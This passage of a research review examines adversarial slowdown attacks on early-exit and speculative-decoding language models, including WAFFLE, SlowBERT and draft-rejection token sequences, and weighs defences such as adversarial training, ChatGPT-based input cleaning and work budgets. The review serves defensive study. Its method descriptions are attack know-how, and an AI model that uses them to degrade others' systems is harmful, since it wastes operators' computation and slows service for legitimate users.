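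The closest recent test concerns speculative decoding, another way to save computation on easy tokens. A drafting method that takes little computation proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, so it needs fewer passes when the drafts are good. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, searched for a 20-token sequence that makes the large model reject more drafts when added to a document. They prepared one sequence per task with full access to the large model, then used it on new inputs.

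Across seven drafting methods on the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, the stronger of the two attacks reduced the speed-up by 12% to 37% on average, depending on the task. The speed-up fell most on news summaries with a method called EAGLE-3, from 3.40× to 1.42×, as the model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. Random sequences of the same length had almost no effect on summaries or mathematics problems, so the slowdown there came from the choice of tokens. The attack also made the summaries much worse, which could reveal it.

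Speculative decoding can be slower than running the large model alone, because the system spends time on drafts even when the large model rejects them. When the model sampled words according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, the attack lowered EAGLE-3's speed-up on summaries from 2.78 to 0.96, which is slightly slower than running without speculative decoding. Some drafting methods are similar to early exits because they write drafts with the large model's early layers, but Jones and colleagues did not test any of those.

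Attacks on early exits may also take less speedup away from newer generative models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) suggests that recent training methods spread information more evenly across the layers, so the model's choice of each token may settle in a later layer. If most tokens can exit only near the top of the network, early exits save little computation even without an attack.

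## What the altered texts show, and whether cleaning them is a defence

Coalson and colleagues examined the texts that WAFFLE produced to find out why they slow a model down, and used the answer to choose a defence. They first tested whether changing more words causes more delay, using 100 altered texts drawn at random from MNLI and QQP, the tasks on which PastFuture lost the most and the least. They found no relationship between the share of words changed and the number of extra layers, and concluded that the delay depends on how the words change rather than how many change.

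The comparison can't show that extra changes have no effect, because WAFFLE stops changing a text once it reaches the target score. A text that reaches the target after one replacement has few changes and a long delay, while a text that is harder to slow down collects many changes and may still exit early. The original exit also limits the delay, since a text that used to exit at layer 10 can be delayed by only two layers.

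In an appendix, Coalson and colleagues use the lack of correlation to question adversarial training, which usually prepares a model for a limited amount of change. They write that a model that resists large changes to its input might not resist small ones. But whatever the correlation across different texts, a model that resists every text with up to ten altered words also resists every text with up to five, because the first group includes the second.

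### Broken grammar and changed names

They then looked for subject-verb mismatches and changed names, two features that earlier research had linked to BERT's predictions. Among 100 QQP texts that were highly effective at slowing DeeBERT, 84% had a subject-verb mismatch and 31% had a changed name. The second share would be higher if it counted only texts that contain a name. In one QNLI question with both features, "Where did the Exposition take place?" became "Whereby did the Shows takes place?"

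These shares are hard to interpret because the team picked the texts for their success and gives no matching count for altered texts that failed. The closest thing to a comparison, ordinary TextFooler and A2T, weakens the case because they produced texts with much the same features but, by the team's account, little slowdown. All these attacks draw replacements from similar lists of near-synonyms and don't check verb endings, so they often break subject-verb agreement.

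Coalson and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks make the model exit early by raising its confidence in a wrong label, as they did on image models, while WAFFLE lowers its confidence in every label. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes the slowdown to the attack's objective, so the grammatical errors could be a by-product of swapping words.

They also suggest that mismatches slow BERT because such sentences are rare in its training data, except in CoLA, which includes unacceptable sentences on purpose. If so, models trained on CoLA should slow down less, but DeeBERT lost 62% of its saving on CoLA and PABEE lost 75%, about the average for each rule.

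A poster about the work, Oregon State University's *Language Models Are Vulnerable to Slowdown*, goes further and suggests that language models can be "confused" in the same way as humans. The team reports no experiment with human readers, and in the paper's appendix it says nearly the opposite, that people spot these mismatches more easily than the models do.

### Confidence that rises and falls between layers

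Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models*, also looked for the cause. Two of them, Yigitcan Kaya and Tudor Dumitras, had worked with Hong on the earlier image papers. According to Gu and colleagues, Varma's group traces slowdown to confidence that oscillates from layer to layer. That explanation could fit with the grammar findings, since broken grammar is a property of the text and oscillation happens inside the model.

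Oscillation should affect the exit rules differently. On a two-label task, PABEE keeps running if the outputs keep crossing 50%, whereas DeeBERT exits at the first confident layer.

Varma and colleagues also found that TextFooler and two other attacks designed to cause wrong answers slow models down as a side effect. Coalson and colleagues call such attacks ineffective for slowing models, and Chen and colleagues found that they don't significantly reduce efficiency. But the WAFFLE experiments partly support Varma and colleagues. Plain TextFooler slowed PastFuture considerably, and although it had little effect on DeeBERT overall, it cut that model's efficacy on CoLA from 0.34 to 0.20. Whether these attacks slow a model seems to depend on the exit rule and the task, so a general claim either way is too strong.

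As a defence, Varma and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on texts in which they have randomly swapped about 20% of the words or replaced them with synonyms. This takes much less work than ordinary adversarial training because it doesn't require running an attack to produce the examples. Gu and colleagues report that the average exit under the SlowBERT attack fell from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than the model's normal exit on unaltered text. In a twelve-layer model, that raises the share of layers skipped under attack from 4% to nearly half.

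The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An owner willing to accept that loss could consider a shallower model with no exits, which an attacker can't slow down in this way.

Varma and colleagues call their method the first approach to mitigating slowdown. Hong and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on image models, and Coalson and colleagues had published tests of defences four months earlier. Varma (2025) still described slowdown as a threat that "lacks defenses" in a doctoral thesis proposal, *Multi-Exit Design Across the Language Model Lifecycle*.

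### Adversarial training on PABEE

Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE models on RTE and SST-2 with Yoo and Qi's method, attacking 20% of the examples in each batch. They used A2T to alter the examples for some models and WAFFLE's version of A2T for others. The table shows how the models did on unaltered text:

| Attack used in training | Patience | RTE: accuracy, efficacy | SST-2: accuracy, efficacy |
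|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 79%, 0.24 | 93%, 0.37 |
| A2T | 6 | 81%, 0.04 | 92%, 0.04 |
| WAFFLE | 6 | 78%, 0.04 | 92%, 0.04 |
| A2T | 2 | 72%, 0.13 | 89%, 0.08 |
| WAFFLE | 2 | 53%, 0.65 | 90%, 0.05 |

With a patience of 6, the trained models almost stopped exiting early. Their efficacy was 0.04, about the same as when every input runs through all twelve layers. Attacks could not slow these models further, but only because early exits were already saving almost no computation.

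The training didn't protect the models' answers from TextFooler either. Under that attack, the trained models scored between 5% and 8%, while PABEE without the training scored 34% on RTE and 22% on SST-2. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that early exits make it harder for an attack to force wrong answers, since a model that never exits early loses that benefit.

The team then lowered the patience to 2, so that only three classifiers in a row had to agree. One model did exit early, but its accuracy on RTE was 53%, close to guessing on a two-label task. The other three still saved very little computation, with efficacies of 0.05 to 0.13. If every classifier chose its label by a coin toss, the average text would exit between layers 6 and 7, for an efficacy of about 0.47. Neighbouring classifiers in these three models therefore disagreed far more often than they would by chance.

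A fault in how the team trained the internal classifiers could explain this. The training may have mainly adjusted the last classifier and left each of the others giving nearly the same label to every text. If those fixed labels alternated from layer to layer, almost no text would exit early, and accuracy would stay high because the last classifier would label nearly every text. If a few neighbouring classifiers shared a label, every text would exit early with that label. The 53% model behaved like this, as neither its accuracy nor its efficacy changed under either attack. Coalson and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

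*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* interprets the PABEE results as a trade-off between resisting slowdown and saving computation, but other studies found a less severe trade-off. Hong and colleagues' adversarially trained image models kept most of their savings on clean images, and Varma and colleagues' fine-tuned language models exited near the middle even under attack. Both sets of models lost accuracy but still benefited from early exits. The PABEE experiment is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training can't work for language models.

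### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

If broken grammar causes the slowdown, correcting it should restore the early exits. Coalson and colleagues tested this defence, called input sanitization, on 50 altered texts each from MNLI and QQP, using PastFuture. They pasted the texts into ChatGPT with the request "Can you fix all of these?" and ran the model on the corrected versions. They did the same with the writing assistant Grammarly, accepting its error corrections but not its style suggestions.

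| | MNLI: accuracy, average exit | QQP: accuracy, average exit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (full test set) | 86%, about layer 6 | 92%, about layer 6 |
| Altered by WAFFLE | 54%, layer 11.5 | 56%, layer 9.6 |
| Altered, then Grammarly | 58%, layer 11.5 | 58%, layer 9.5 |
| Altered, then ChatGPT | 66%, layer 7.5 | 80%, layer 7.1 |

The paper appears to swap MNLI and QQP in its Grammarly results, because the starting exits it gives for them are the reverse of those in the ChatGPT test. The table switches them back. The conclusion is the same either way, since Grammarly barely helped on either task.

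ChatGPT recovered roughly 70% of the lost layers, but accuracy remained 20 points below normal on MNLI and 12 below on QQP. In conference slides also titled *BERT Lost Patience*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues describe the recovery as increases in efficacy of 91% and 375%. The larger figure fits MNLI, where the attack had left so little saving that even a small recovery would be a large percentage increase.

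With only 50 texts per task, each text counts for two percentage points. The gain on MNLI is six more correct answers, which could be chance if ChatGPT also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The gain on QQP is twelve. The fall in exit layers is more convincing because it is large, although the team doesn't report how much it varied between texts.

Cleaning may be unable to fully recover some of the original texts because the attack destroys information. WAFFLE changed the MNLI sentence "I'll make him straight" to "I'll implement him consecutive." A good editor could turn that into proper English but would have to guess the original meaning. Cleaning would also defeat the purpose of CoLA, which asks the model to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, because the cleaner would correct the unacceptable sentences first.

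Grammarly's failure also casts some doubt on the grammar explanation. Grammarly is meant to correct mismatched verbs, so either it missed most of them or correcting them wasn't enough. Coalson and colleagues don't report how many it fixed, and they acknowledge not knowing which abilities let ChatGPT succeed.

Testing ChatGPT on unaltered texts would have helped explain why cleaned texts exit earlier. ChatGPT may undo the attack's changes, or it may rewrite any text into plain, standard English that is easy for the model. In the second case, unaltered texts would also exit earlier after cleaning. The test would also have measured how often ChatGPT damages a good text, which matters because an operator can't tell which texts need cleaning and would have to clean them all.

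The team also didn't test an attacker who knows about the cleaning. Such an attacker could pass each candidate text through ChatGPT during the search and keep only the changes that still cause delay afterwards. Coalson and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, and that relying on an outside model the defender can't control may allow stronger attacks.

Results on images suggest caution about relying on cleaning as a defence. Gu and colleagues describe DefQ, which compresses images to remove DeepSloth's changes and restored early-exit rates to at least 85%. Its developers expected such methods to withstand an attacker who adapts. *GateDrain* (2026) tested twelve ways of cleaning images, including compression and added noise, on a system that sends uncertain images from a device to the cloud. Attacks adapted to the cleaning defeated all twelve, again sending at least 99.8%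 of images to the cloud. Rewriting a sentence is less predictable than compressing an image, so the same kind of attack may be harder on text, but this has not been tested for WAFFLE.

### What cleaning would cost

The slides also allow a rough estimate of the cost. Coalson and colleagues put BERT at about $0.52 per million queries and XLM-RoBERTa XXL, which has 10.7 billion parameters, at about $70. An exit rule that halves BERT's computation therefore saves about $0.26 per million queries, and a slowdown attack can take away no more than that. Running the larger model on every query would cost about 270 times as much as the exit rule saves. A chat model would probably cost more than a model of the same size that only reads the text, because it also has to write the corrected version.

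The benefit is smaller still because cleaning only helps with altered queries. On MNLI, it made them exit four layers earlier on average, which is a third of a full run and saves about $0.17 per million altered queries. An operator who only wants to protect BERT's running costs would do better to switch the exits off, which costs $0.26 per million queries and leaves no early-exit savings for a slowdown attacker to remove.

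Cleaning a text with a model of the larger size would also add far more delay than the attack does. According to the slides, BERT takes 0.05 seconds to process 100 tokens, while the larger model takes 6.71 seconds.

Coalson and colleagues concede that the running time would make their countermeasures "useless from a pure runtime standpoint", but say the tests were exploratory and meant to help explain why certain texts slow a model down. That is a reasonable purpose, but it doesn't support the heading in their slides, which calls sanitization "an effective countermeasure". Their appendix more accurately describes the available cleaners as either far too slow or not helpful enough.

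Hong and his co-authors suggest running an open model such as Vicuna-13B in-house, so that users' texts aren't sent to an outside company. Cleaning would still be expensive, because Vicuna-13B has more than 100 times as many parameters as BERT. It could be worth the cost if the protected model were much larger than the cleaner, or if the operator already rewrote every input for another reason. The researchers point out that the commercial model Claude 2 already filtered its inputs, but a filter that screens texts doesn't necessarily rewrite them.

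### Defences proposed since

Gu and colleagues favour work budgets, which limit how much computation a system does on each input and do not try to recognise attacks. An attacker can search for inputs that a detector misses, but the limit applies to every input. It also restricts legitimate inputs that need more computation than it allows.

An early-exit model's last layer already sets such a limit. An operator could set a lower one, for example by making every text exit by layer 9. An attack could then force at most about three quarters of the full computation, but difficult texts would get the ninth classifier's answer even when its confidence was low. Gu and colleagues' table of defences includes no test of this on an early-exit language model.

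The closest test is on images. *GateDrain* proposes Bounded Escalation, which limits how much work devices can send to the cloud. If the cloud refuses a request, the user gets the answer the device has already computed. Gu and colleagues report that, against an attacker who uses many identities, adding a combined limit on all untrusted requests cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cloud also refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users without a verified identity, up from 2.8%, and estimated accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

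Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) try to make exit decisions more reliable in *Beyond Greedy Exits*. Their method, UAT, multiplies a classifier's confidence by a second network's estimate of how far to trust it, and lets the input exit when the product reaches a threshold. UAT keeps adjusting the threshold during use, rewarding confident, reliable answers and penalising each layer used. They report speed-ups of 1.70 to 2.10 times with less than a 2% drop in performance.

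UAT addresses overconfident classifiers and changes in the data, not slowdown attacks. A text altered to keep every classifier's confidence low would still score low and run through many layers. If many such texts arrived, the penalty for late exits might lower the threshold for everyone. That would restore some speed, but other users' texts would exit with less reliable answers.

In a dissertation at Stevens Institute of Technology, Akinsanya adjusts classifiers' confidence during training for a different purpose, to stop response times from leaking information. Hiding the exit layer could also hinder SlowBERT, which infers that layer from response times. An operator could hide it more simply by holding every answer until a fixed time after the request, which would still save computation but give up the faster responses. Holding answers would not stop an attacker who prepares texts on a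 surrogate model.
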